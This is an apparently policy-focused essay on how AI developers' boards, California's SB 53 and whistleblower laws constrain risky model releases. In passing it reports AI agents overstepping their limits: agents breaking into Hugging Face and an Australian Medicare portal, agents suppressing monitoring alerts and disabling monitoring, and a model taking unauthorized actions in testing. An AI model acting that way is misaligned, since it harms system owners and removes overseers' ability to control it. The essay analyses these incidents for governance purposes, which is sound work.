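The two OpenAI boards overlap much more than the chart suggests. When the reorganization took effect, nearly every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the Group's board. The undertakings require only that two Foundation directors, including Kolter, stay off the Group's board, and they gave OpenAI a year to comply. If the Foundation wanted to punish the company's directors for a reckless release, it would be relying largely on those same directors to make that decision.

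The Foundation also has a financial interest that Anthropic's trust lacks. Its stake was worth about $130 billion at the time of the reorganization, and it funds its charitable work from that wealth. If delaying a model lowers the company's value, the Foundation has less to spend on medical research, so its directors could sincerely believe that releasing the model would do more good. The duty to consider only the mission on safety questions helps guard against stockholders' greed, but it helps less against this reasoning, because doing good is part of the mission.

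Outsiders do not know how the committee uses its power, or whether it has ever blocked a release. In November 2025 Kolter told AP that the committee could ask OpenAI to delay a release until certain safeguards were in place, but he would not say whether it had ever done so, because its proceedings are confidential. OpenAI could publish the number of releases the committee has delayed each year without revealing anything useful to a competitor.

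### The removal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's old board used about the strongest power a board has. On 17 November 2023, four of its six directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive and as a director, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They had the legal right to do this. Microsoft, which had invested roughly $13 billion in the business, had no seat on the board.

Within days, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had voted to remove Altman, also signed it. Five days after the dismissal, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Three of those four directors, including Sutskever, lost their seats.

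Loyalty to Altman was only one reason for the revolt. Employees were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the sale would probably have collapsed if the dismissal had stood. The directors also weakened their position by giving the staff almost no explanation. Even so, a board's legal power to dismiss the chief executive is of little use if most of the company will leave with him.

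The evidence that executives overrode a safety warning in this episode is weak. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the events for OpenAI's next board. According to the company's summary of the findings, published in March 2024, the old directors had acted within their discretion, and the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust rather than concern about product safety.

Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that the board learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter and that Altman had several times given directors inaccurate accounts of the company's safety processes. Bret Taylor, the new chair, responded by pointing to WilmerHale's conclusions. If Toner is right, the old board could appoint and dismiss people but couldn't tell how well the company's safety processes worked, which would make even an effective power hard to use wisely.

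The power to delay one model may be more useful than the larger power to dismiss a chief executive, because employees are unlikely to resign en masse over a safety committee's request for six more weeks of tests. OpenAI's present committee has the power to delay a model. At Anthropic, trustees who disliked a release would have to work through directors, and in a serious conflict they might face mass resignations. If Mowshowitz has read the prospectus correctly, Anthropic's employees could also join the founders in voting to overrule the trustees.

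### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved the public release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Reuters, relaying a Wall Street Journal story in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, reported that during internal tests the model had sometimes done things it was not authorized to do.

This is good evidence that a sound finding can change a decision at a frontier developer. The delay was probably expensive. Mowshowitz judged Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 clearly the best model available that autumn, and expected it to stay ahead at least until OpenAI released a later version of Astra.

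The delay is much weaker evidence that OpenAI's governance works, because the reporting attributes the decision to the company without establishing who made it. The executives may have accepted advice from their own safety staff, the Safety and Security Committee may have required the delay, or the executives may have acted because they expected the committee to require it. If the committee insisted, it has real power that held up even when using it was costly to the company. If the executives decided alone, the public still depends on their judgement, which may change with the next model if competition is closer or the test result is less clear.

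OpenAI also had selfish reasons to wait. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face two months earlier, and another model exceeding its authority while customers were using it could have done the company far more harm than a missed launch. A harder test would be a finding about a danger that customers would not notice and competitors were ignoring.

A company that shelves a model's public release may still use the model internally. If GPT-6.1 Astra remains in internal use, Transluce may be unable to publish anything it finds about the model. A safety committee should have a say in whether to stop a model's internal use as well as its release.

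### Delaware's duty to oversee safety

Anthropic and OpenAI Group are both Delaware corporations, so Delaware's courts require their directors to make a good-faith effort to oversee the company, in addition to any duties the founders created. Two rulings have applied this requirement to product safety.

In 2015, ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries caused an outbreak of listeria, a bacterial infection that killed three people. A stockholder sued the directors. According to the complaint, the board had no committee for food safety, no regular schedule for discussing it, and no rule requiring managers to report bad test results to the board, although managers had received several. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed the case to proceed. The court reasoned that food safety was "mission critical" to a company that made only ice cream, so the directors had to try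 to set up a board-level system for monitoring it.

Delaware's Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to Boeing in 2021, after two crashes of its 737 MAX killed 346 people. Stockholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety and that the directors had failed to respond properly to the first crash. The court let those claims go ahead. Boeing's directors settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid, and the company agreed to add a director with relevant safety expertise. Neither ruling found that the directors had breached their duty, because both came before a trial.

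Under these rulings, an AI developer would take a legal risk if its board never discussed dangerous capabilities. The duty mainly concerns the power to receive information, and it gives directors a personal reason to demand safety reports. California's SB 53 adds quarterly reports on concerns that employees raise, and September's White House accord also calls for a board committee.

But directors who set up a committee, read its reports and then approve a risky release have largely met the Delaware duty, provided they don't knowingly break the law. Courts are reluctant to punish directors for an informed business decision that turns out badly. Blue Bell and Boeing also worked under detailed safety regulations, and a court might be slower to condemn a board for neglecting a danger that the law hardly covers. Stockholders sue over this duty on the company's behalf, so people injured by a product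 need some other claim.

Directors of public benefit corporations have still more freedom. Morrison Foerster's *Delaware Court of Chancery Examines Fiduciary Duties of PBC Directors* (2026) describes a July ruling about MPower Financing, whose stockholders objected to a deal that gave control to two lenders. The court dismissed their suit, holding that such directors need not seek the highest possible sale price. The law protects a director who balances profit against the public benefit if the decision is informed, disinterested and not so bad that no sensible person would approve it.

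Anthropic's legal form should protect a director who wants to delay a lucrative model for safety's sake. It gives almost as much protection to a director who weighs the same evidence and votes to release the model, so it allows the board to choose caution but doesn't require it.

### The authority proposed after Columbia

A different model comes from NASA's second shuttle disaster. In January 2003, insulating foam struck Columbia's left wing shortly after launch. Engineers tried three times to get images of the damage while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers did not pursue their requests. Columbia broke up on its return on 1 February, killing all seven crew members. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that engineers had to prove the situation was unsafe, much as they had before the Challenger disaster.

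The investigators recommended an independent technical authority that would set the shuttle's technical requirements and be the only body able to grant exceptions to them. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly, run the system for analysing hazards, and independently verify that the shuttle was ready to launch. NASA's headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for costs or schedules.

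Such an authority would not appoint anyone to a board, but it would have the other two powers. It would produce much of the safety information itself, and it could hold up the launch by refusing to grant an exception or verify readiness. An AI developer could copy it by giving one office sole control of the thresholds in its safety framework and a budget that did not depend on release dates. If a model missed a threshold, product managers would then have to get an exception from someone who gained nothing from releasing it.

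NASA strengthened its technical authorities, but the head of the agency could still overrule them. In 2006 its chief engineer and its head of safety both declined to endorse the launch of the shuttle Discovery because they worried that foam could again break off and damage it. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, and Discovery flew safely. He had argued that the crew could shelter in the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle, and both officials agreed that this was possible.

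One safe flight does not show that Griffin judged the risk correctly. But he heard the objection directly from the people who made it, answered it in public and took responsibility for the decision. None of this happened on the night before the Challenger launch. An AI company could require the same steps of a chief executive who overrules its safety office, even if it will not give that office a veto.

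### Why a board cannot correct a biased finding

These boards and trusts can change a company's decisions, but they mostly have to rely on the findings they receive. Suppose that 20 of every 100 models are dangerous and that the company's research correctly reports the danger in 8 of them, with no false alarms. A board that acts on every warning stops those 8, but it also receives 92 reassuring reports, 12 of which are wrong. The directors could stop those 12 models by rejecting every reassuring report, but they would also block the 80 safe ones. More courage or independence would not help them tell which reports are wrong.

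Columbia's managers faced this difficulty as well as the ones they created themselves. Engineers from Boeing, the contractor that analysed the foam strike, gave them a slide whose title suggested that the available test data were conservative. Further down, the slide noted that the piece of foam was far outside the range of the tests, at about 1,920 cubic inches compared with 3. Even if nobody slanted the slide on purpose, a busy manager who read the title would have been reassured, whether or not that manager was independent.

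A board can still notice that a finding is weak. A director shown the bioweapons trial with twenty volunteers could ask how likely such a small study was to detect a real danger, and refuse to approve the release until somebody ran a larger one. The board would then be ordering better research rather than correcting the finding through its authority over executives. It would need someone outside the original team to do that research, because otherwise the same people, with the same launch date in mind, may design the second study.

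The directors on OpenAI's committee will receive Transluce's unredacted findings directly, rather than through the company's own safety staff.

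## Duties to disclose

Disclosure laws can require a developer to publish its safety rules and test results, but they still let it release a dangerous model. Outsiders can then see what the developer did and penalize it, for example by suing it or taking their business elsewhere.

### How disclosure changes a decision

In the hypothetical case of the large bioweapons trial, the safety team reported that the model had met the framework's trigger for stronger safeguards, and the executives shipped the model without them. Only insiders would know that the company had broken its own rule if the framework and the result were both secret. Requiring the company to publish the framework in advance and the result at launch would let anyone compare the two and see the violation.

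Suppose that delaying a launch by two months would cost the company $40 million, and that a scandal over the broken rule would cost it $100 million. If everything is kept secret, the chance of a leak is 10%. The expected cost of a scandal is then $10 million, so executives who care only about money launch on time. If a disclosure duty raises the chance of a scandal to 60%, the expected cost rises to $60 million, and the same executives delay the launch without being ordered to.

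The result depends on how much a scandal would cost the company. If customers don't care and prosecutors are busy, a scandal might cost only $20 million, and the executives would launch even if exposure were certain. So disclosure works only when somebody reads the documents, understands them and has some power over the company. Executives can also avoid a scandal without delaying the launch, by writing a vaguer rule or running a weaker test.

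### What SB 53 requires

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its heaviest duties apply to large frontier developers, meaning those with annual revenue above $500 million. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, as published by Public.Law, requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with a safety framework covering ten topics. These include the developer's thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its use of outside assessors, its response to incidents, and how it reviews safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. The law lists the topics but leaves the content to the company, so a framework with a very high danger threshold could still comply.

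The company must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report for each new model, with basic facts such as the model's intended uses. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, puts the law's threshold for a catastrophe at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. The transparency report is due before or at the model's release. A company can therefore publish it on launch day, when readers are too late to object, and the duty can then affect the release only if executives anticipate the reaction.

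Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services (OES), the state agency that manages disasters, summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, including models that the public never sees. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets.

Any frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to OES within 15 days of discovering it, as the National Law Review explains. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

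The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about a large developer's compliance with its own framework. Reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt. Companies may redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full text for five years. In the summer of 2026, evaluators at OpenAI could not give readers such a description.

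A large developer that breaks these rules or its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* (Public.Law). Only the state's Attorney General can sue to collect it.

| Disclosure | Who receives it | What the recipient can do |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The public | Compare it with the company's conduct and report a breach to the Attorney General |
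| Justification for a material change | The public | Criticize it, but not reject it |
| Transparency report | The public | Check it against the framework, or decide not to use the model |
| Summary of internal risk assessments | OES | Monitor the risk, but not order a change |
| Incident report | OES, or another authority in an emergency | Alert other officials |

In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Ziosi and twelve co-authors (2026) explain the reasoning behind this design. AI changes so quickly that detailed rules may soon be out of date, but waiting could leave the public exposed. The law therefore relies on companies, which have much of the expertise, to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, and it gives government bodies a role in verifying that evidence. Ziosi and colleagues are sympathetic to the law, and some of them have since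 joined bodies it affects. Among them are Cuéllar, the former Anthropic trustee, and Michael Chen, who now works for OES.

Most of SB 53's duties produce information that can be used for verification, but the law provides less power to verify. OES receives summaries, which omit the details that would show whether a test was any good.

### A pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, used to contain a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped the pledge in a rewritten version that took effect on 24 February 2026. That month, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

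SB 53 punishes a company for breaking its framework but not for weakening it. Suppose that in March Anthropic's safeguards had been inadequate and a rival had been close behind. Carrying on would have broken the old version of Anthropic's framework and exposed the company to a penalty, but the new version would have allowed it. The company's remaining duty was to publish the change and a justification, and the law sets no standard for judging that justification.

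There is a reasonable case for the change. If the most cautious developer pauses alone, less cautious ones may take the lead, and the world may be no safer. A pledge that the company would abandon under pressure also misleads anyone who relies on it, so it may be better to drop the pledge openly than to break it quietly. Because both versions were public, reporters could tell readers what had been removed. But Anthropic had been publishing its framework for years before the law required it to, so little of this transparency is due to SB 53.

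The law may encourage weaker frameworks. A company can now be penalized for breaking a promise to pause, but it faces little risk if it promised only to "consider" pausing. It is unclear whether this affected Anthropic's decision, and a million-dollar penalty is small compared with the cost of a pause. Still, a cautious lawyer at any developer would recommend the looser wording. Legislators could reduce the problem by making a company wait, say, 60 days between announcing a weaker rule and relying on it. This would give customers and officials time to respond and prevent executives from dropping a rule as soon as it became inconvenient.

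### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity risk in its framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, read the framework as requiring extra safeguards at that level to stop a model from deceiving its developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. It accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing the model without them. OpenAI kept the requirement but disputed the group's interpretation of it.

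OpenAI denied this, Nolan reports. It said the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. GPT-5.3-Codex, it said, had not shown that ability. OpenAI admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and pointed to a clarification in the safety report it had published with the model. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode replied that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. Encode was one of three sponsors of SB 53, according to a California Legislature analysis, so it had an interest in a strict reading.

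The dispute also depended on a weak measurement of long-range autonomy. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive test and relied on substitutes and its own experts' judgement. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. An outsider with the right access could have tested this claim, but the law gave nobody that access.

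The timing of the clarification is more suspicious than its content. A company that interprets its rule in the same document that reports the result can choose an interpretation the result satisfies. If OpenAI had amended the framework a month earlier, its explanation would have been much easier to believe.

Disclosure still helped here, because without the published framework and safety report the Midas Project would have had nothing to compare. Since the start of 2026, a breach has also been a violation of SB 53, whereas before it would only have been an embarrassment. But Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, was scathing about how little the law requires of a company: "just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice and communicate honestly about it".

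The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No alleged violation of SB 53, including this one, has led to a publicly known penalty or ruling. The office may lack capacity as much as evidence. Industry Insider's *DOJ Anticipates Consulting Opportunity, Developing IT Needs* reports that the state's Department of Justice, which the Attorney General heads, requested $4.3 million to carry out new mandates, including enforcement of SB 53. The department planned to start hiring only once it had the money.

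### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent entered an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. For at least ten weeks after the intrusion, the government had no warning from OpenAI that it should investigate.

SB 53 limits such delays only for critical safety incidents, and the Medicare intrusion probably wasn't one. If it had been, a report on 10 September would have met the law's deadline only if OpenAI had discovered the intrusion on or after 26 August. Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) lists the kinds of incident that count. Most involve death, injury or a catastrophe that has already happened, and no such harm from the intrusion is publicly known. The remaining kind is a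 model that deceptively bypasses its developer's controls outside testing and significantly increases catastrophic risk. The intrusion might qualify if the agent deceived OpenAI, but only if entering a health portal could also be shown to have made a catastrophe significantly more likely.

California said that the July attack on Hugging Face did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). That attack went on for days and was much larger than the Medicare intrusion, so the Medicare intrusion almost certainly did not meet the threshold either.

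A lower threshold would leave two other problems. First, the 15 days begin when the company discovers an incident, so the time between the intrusion in June and its discovery in August would not count. This gives developers that monitor their agents poorly more time to report. Second, the report goes to California's OES, which may pass it to the governor, the legislature, federal officials and other state agencies, but SB 53 does not require the company to tell the victim, so OpenAI could have met the deadline without informing Australia.

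The delay was not unusual. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* notes that AI companies have often disclosed similar breakouts weeks or months later, sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for disclosing such incidents and said it would lean toward transparency "even when significance is uncertain". This threshold for disclosure is lower than the state's and would probably cover the Medicare case, but OpenAI can change it because it is the company's own policy.

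In August, OpenAI had also urged California to strengthen SB 53, which it originally opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Legislators had weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry (Winshell, 2025, *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*). Some limit on reporting is sensible, since OES could miss a serious incident among hundreds of trivial ones, but unauthorized entry into a government health system is not trivial. A better rule would cover serious intrusions into other people's computers, require developers to notify the victim, and count the reporting deadline from when a competent developer would have noticed the intrusion.

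### What the state can do with a disclosure

One objection to SB 53 is that it informs the state about decisions the state has no power to change. OES cannot order a developer to delay a model, add a safeguard or stop using a model internally. If a company sent it a summary describing a grave danger, OES could raise the alarm, but the company could carry on.

Defenders of disclosure can reply that the law creates violations that did not exist before. In the invented case of the ignored trial, the executives broke their own published framework. If the transparency report then claimed that the company had followed it, they probably also made a false statement. An employee with a copy of the safety team's memo can now show that the launch was illegal, instead of having to persuade people that it was unwise. SB 53 protects some employees who report such violations, and the Attorney General, unlike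 OES, can then sue.

The reply describes the law correctly but overestimates how much the fines would deter the company. Two violations would cost it at most $2 million, and it gained $40 million by launching on time, so the penalty alone would not deter it even if punishment were certain. The larger threat is that a proven violation might also lead to lost customers, lawsuits under other laws or a court order.

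California's lawsuit against OpenAI is the best available test of that threat. Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed the company at the end of September and sued on 16 November over the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. The caption of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws rather than SB 53. These older, broader laws can apply to an attack that fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, and they let a judge order a company to change its conduct.

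Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested models in secure environments under constant oversight, but failed to follow its internal policies and missed signs that agents had already escaped. The public assurances are central to this argument because prosecutors can compare them with what happened. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta also cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

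California's suit against OpenAI seeks better monitoring, secure testing environments and the profits from the allegedly risky practices. It also seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*. At that rate, the penalties for 400 violations would equal one maximum penalty under SB 53. Giving up the profits could cost the company far more than either penalty, because the amount rises with what it gained.

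OpenAI denies that it has been secretive. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit singles out OpenAI for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. He said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports and would continue to work with the Attorney General. No court has ruled on the allegations.

So the evidence only partly supports the reply to the objection. The state can try to force a company to change course, but it has had to sue to do so, four months after the attack and largely without using SB 53. It also had trouble getting information. Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with a little public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to describe every incident it knew of. He also says the company admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times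 during testing. If so, the public had learned of only a small part of the problem under the existing disclosure rules. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), his office is asking anyone with relevant information to come forward.

The suit may also make companies less candid. OpenAI's October report on its monitoring was useful to other developers, but a month later it became evidence against the company. Executives will remember this when deciding whether to publish similar reports. A prosecutor cannot ignore published evidence, but the law could reduce penalties for prompt disclosure and increase them for concealment. SB 53 may allow this, since it already ties the size of a penalty to the severity of the violation.

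California officials seem to think disclosure is not enough. Two days after Bonta sued, the state recommended legislation with safety standards, continuing oversight of developers and ways to respond to emergencies (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*). With emergency powers, the state might be able to act on an alarming summary before a model did any damage.

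### Publishing a biased finding

Disclosure can also spread a bad result. In the hypothetical trial with only twenty volunteers, the developer would state in its transparency report that it had found "no significant uplift". The statement is true, so the ban on false statements would be hard to apply. Even if a prosecutor called it misleading, the developer could answer that its staff believed it and a standard statistical test supported it. The report would satisfy SB 53 and reassure the public about a dangerous model.

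A test summary in a transparency report might be more reassuring than an ordinary press release, because readers may assume that officials have checked a document the law requires. SB 53 does not require OES to check these reports before release, and a summary need not say how many people took part in a trial. With that number, a statistician could work out in a few minutes whether the trial was so small that it would usually miss a danger of a given size. Requiring companies to publish the sample size, the model version and the time allowed would cost very little and reveal few secrets.

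Some bias would remain even under a duty to disclose. Anthropic disclosed how many people took part in its staff survey on Claude Opus 4.6, but METR could find the survey's flaws only because it also saw the questions and answers.

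## Whistleblower protections

Employees are often the first to know that a published safety summary is misleading or that an executive has overruled a warning, and they can lose a great deal by telling anyone. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in vested shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, but the law offered him little protection, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). In June 2024 he and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter about a gap in ordinary whistleblower laws. Those laws protect people who report illegal conduct, but the risks that worried these employees were not yet illegal.

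SB 53 partly closes the gap in California through section 1107.1 of the state's Labor Code. How much the section helps an employee depends on her job, what she reports, whom she tells and the remedies a court can grant.

### Who is covered and what they may report

The section protects a *covered employee*, someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The team that ran the hypothetical bioweapons trial would clearly qualify. LawAI's legal analysis *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds the limits of the category unclear. It could be read broadly to include anyone who works on information security, since the theft of a model can be a critical safety incident, or narrowly to include only the staff who deal with catastrophic risks. A court may have to choose between these readings.

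A covered employee may report that the developer has violated SB 53's transparency rules, for example by breaking its own safety framework. She may also report a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. Protecting this second kind of report is the law's main improvement over California's older law. For either kind, she needs "reasonable cause to believe" what she reports, so she is still protected if she makes an honest and reasonable mistake.

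The definition of catastrophic risk is much more restrictive. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things in that incident:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
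- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human supervision;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

A cyberattack that a human criminal directs does not count, LawAI points out, however large it is.

Other employees must rely on section 1102.5, California's general whistleblower law. It protects any employee who reports a violation of the law, including SB 53, but not one who reports a danger that breaks no law. Neither section protects contractors or outside evaluators. This is a serious omission, because frontier developers often use contractors for safety testing. LawAI thinks a contractor who works full-time for one company might persuade a court that she is an employee. METR's researchers at Anthropic can see much of what an employee sees, yet SB 53 would not stop Anthropic from ending their access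 in retaliation for going to the Attorney General.

### Where a report can go

A covered employee may report a problem to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct it. The Attorney General runs a telephone hotline for these reports.

SB 53 doesn't define "federal authority", and LawAI warns that the term may not include members of Congress. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that twenty House Democrats asked Sam Altman to protect whistleblowers at OpenAI at the end of October 2026. An employee who wanted to send those Democrats evidence of a danger could not be sure that section 1107.1 covered him.

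The Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' incident reports, is missing from the list too. Because it is a government agency, the general law still protects employees who report violations to it, but not those who report a danger that involves no violation. SB 53 also does not expressly protect someone who goes to the press or the public, even if the danger is imminent. An employee of a frontier developer who gave documents to the *Wall Street Journal*, as Frances Haugen did, would have no protection under section 1107.1 for doing so.

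Large developers must also provide an internal process through which covered employees can anonymously report what they believe in good faith to be a catastrophic danger or a violation of SB 53. The company must update the employee every month on the status of its investigation and the actions it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses.

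The quarterly report may be the most useful part of the section, because it can bring a sound finding to people who can stop a release. Before the Challenger launch, managers decided whether the launch director heard the engineers' objection. A system like this one would have taken that decision away from them, but it would have been far too slow for a launch the next morning. It could also be too slow for an AI company. If directors see reports only every 91 days and a launch is three weeks away, a report filed today has about a 23% chance of reaching them in time. Companies are free to pass on urgent reports sooner, and the law could require them to.

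Anonymity may not last. If only five people worked on a test, their managers can probably guess which of them complained, and LawAI notes that SB 53 does not explicitly bar a company from trying to find out. An employee with honest suspicions but weak evidence can use the internal process, which requires only good faith, but she is protected from retaliation only if she had reasonable cause. She could follow the rules, lose her anonymity and have no claim under section 1107.1.

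The law also doesn't specify who runs the process. A company could give the job to its own lawyers, whose duty is to the company. Many researchers would hesitate to use such a channel after what Sattizahn told Congress about Meta's lawyers.

### What a court can do

An employee who suffers retaliation can sue the company herself. If she was dismissed, for example, she has to show that her report was probably a contributing factor. The company then loses unless it proves by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate, independent reasons.

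The burden of proof matters because the employer usually controls the evidence and can nearly always offer another explanation. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI said her departure had nothing to do with those concerns and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right. Section 1107.1 might not have helped her prove retaliation, since a danger to children from a chatbot would rarely meet the definition of catastrophic risk.

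Under *California § 1107.1* (Counsel Stack, 2025), a judge can order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues, and must consider whether its conduct is frightening other employees into silence. An appeal does not suspend the order. If the employee wins, the court can make the company pay her lawyers. The section also forbids contracts that prevent a covered employee from making a protected report, so a company can't use a confidentiality agreement to stop her from going to the Attorney General.

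The fine is small, at up to $10,000 per employee for each violation, payable to the employee, according to the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Laws that Prohibit Retaliation and Discrimination*. The maximum penalty for breaking SB 53's transparency rules is a hundred times as much. A company with revenue of $500 million a year, SB 53's threshold for a large company, takes in $10,000 about every ten minutes.

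The fine may not apply to every report. LawAI assumes that it does, but the text on FindLaw ties it to violations of section 1102.5. A company might argue that it does not owe the fine to an employee who reported under section 1107.1 only a danger that broke no law. A court could still award her damages, which might be far larger than the fine if she had lost valuable shares.

None of these remedies deals with the danger she reported. The Attorney General can sue the company if the report reveals a violation, but LawAI finds that he has no clear mandate to intervene if the danger is lawful. He can still pass the report to the governor, the legislature, federal officials or another state agency. Employees' reports are exempt from public records requests, but starting in 2027 the Attorney General must give the legislature and governor an anonymized annual summary of the reports his office has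 reviewed. These summaries should be the first official indication of whether employees use the law.

### Three reports under the statute

In the second version of the bioweapons story, executives shipped the model despite a sound finding that it had met the trigger for stronger safeguards. If they then claimed in the transparency report that they had followed their framework, a safety researcher with the original memo could report both the violation of the framework and the false statement to the Attorney General. A colleague in marketing who happened to see the memo could do the same under the general law. A contractor who helped run the trial could not rely on either section.

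SB 53 works best in this case, because the Attorney General can sue over what the researcher tells him. It works much less well after the trial with only twenty volunteers, because the public statement, "no significant uplift", was true and the researcher may have only a hunch that the model is dangerous. Findings capture misleads the board and also leaves a potential whistleblower short of evidence.

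Suppose the framework lets executives reject the safety team's advice, and they do so openly and without saying anything false. They have broken no rule, so the colleague in marketing loses her protection. The safety researcher keeps hers only if she has reasonable cause to believe that the release poses a specific and substantial catastrophic danger. The large trial probably gives her that cause. If the team had only asked for two more months of testing, it might not yet know enough to call any danger specific. Because the release is lawful, the Attorney General may be unable to do much, so the researcher's best hope is that the directors see her report before the launch.

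For the third report, suppose an employee learns that an AI agent, working unsupervised, could sabotage a chemical plant and kill about 30 workers, and that her company intends to deploy it anyway. If no law forbids the deployment, section 1107.1 does not protect her, because the expected toll is below the threshold. If 25 serious injuries were also expected, the total of 55 people would be enough to meet it. A 10% chance of killing 300 people also has an expected toll of 30, but it could qualify because the incident, if it happened, would be well above the threshold.

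This definition of catastrophic risk does not add together deaths from separate incidents. According to the Associated Press, at least eight states are suing OpenAI, and their claims include that its chatbot coached people to kill themselves. OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving the model. If the states are right, such deaths would occur one at a time, so a safety researcher who warned of them could not use the catastrophic-risk provision.

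| Report | Covered employee | Other employee | Contractor or outside evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| False public claim about catastrophic risk | Protected | Protected under the general law | Not protected |
| Lawful release against safety advice | Protected only if the danger is catastrophic | Not protected | Not protected |
| Lawful danger expected to kill 30 people | Usually not protected | Not protected | Not protected |

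A high threshold is defensible in rules about which risks a company must plan for, since planning is expensive. It is much harder to defend when it determines whether a company may fire an employee for telling the Attorney General about 30 likely deaths. If the employee is wrong, the main harm is that the Attorney General's staff lose some time. LawAI calls the 50-person threshold unprecedented and notes that New York's general whistleblower law covers a danger of significant harm to even one person.

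### The federal bill and the European rules

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with bipartisan support, would fill several of these gaps. It would cover contractors and former employees, who could report a violation of federal law involving AI, a security lapse that might let someone steal the technology, or a company's failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" from AI. The bill doesn't require a minimum number of deaths, and it includes Congress among the recipients of these reports.

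An employee who suffered retaliation would complain to the Department of Labor and could go to federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. She could get her job back, double back pay, and damages. The company could not force her into private arbitration. California law is weak on this point. A state law bars employers from making employees give up their right to sue, but according to the Department of Industrial Relations, an injunction prevents its Labor Commissioner from enforcing that law against arbitration agreements covered by the Federal Arbitration Act.

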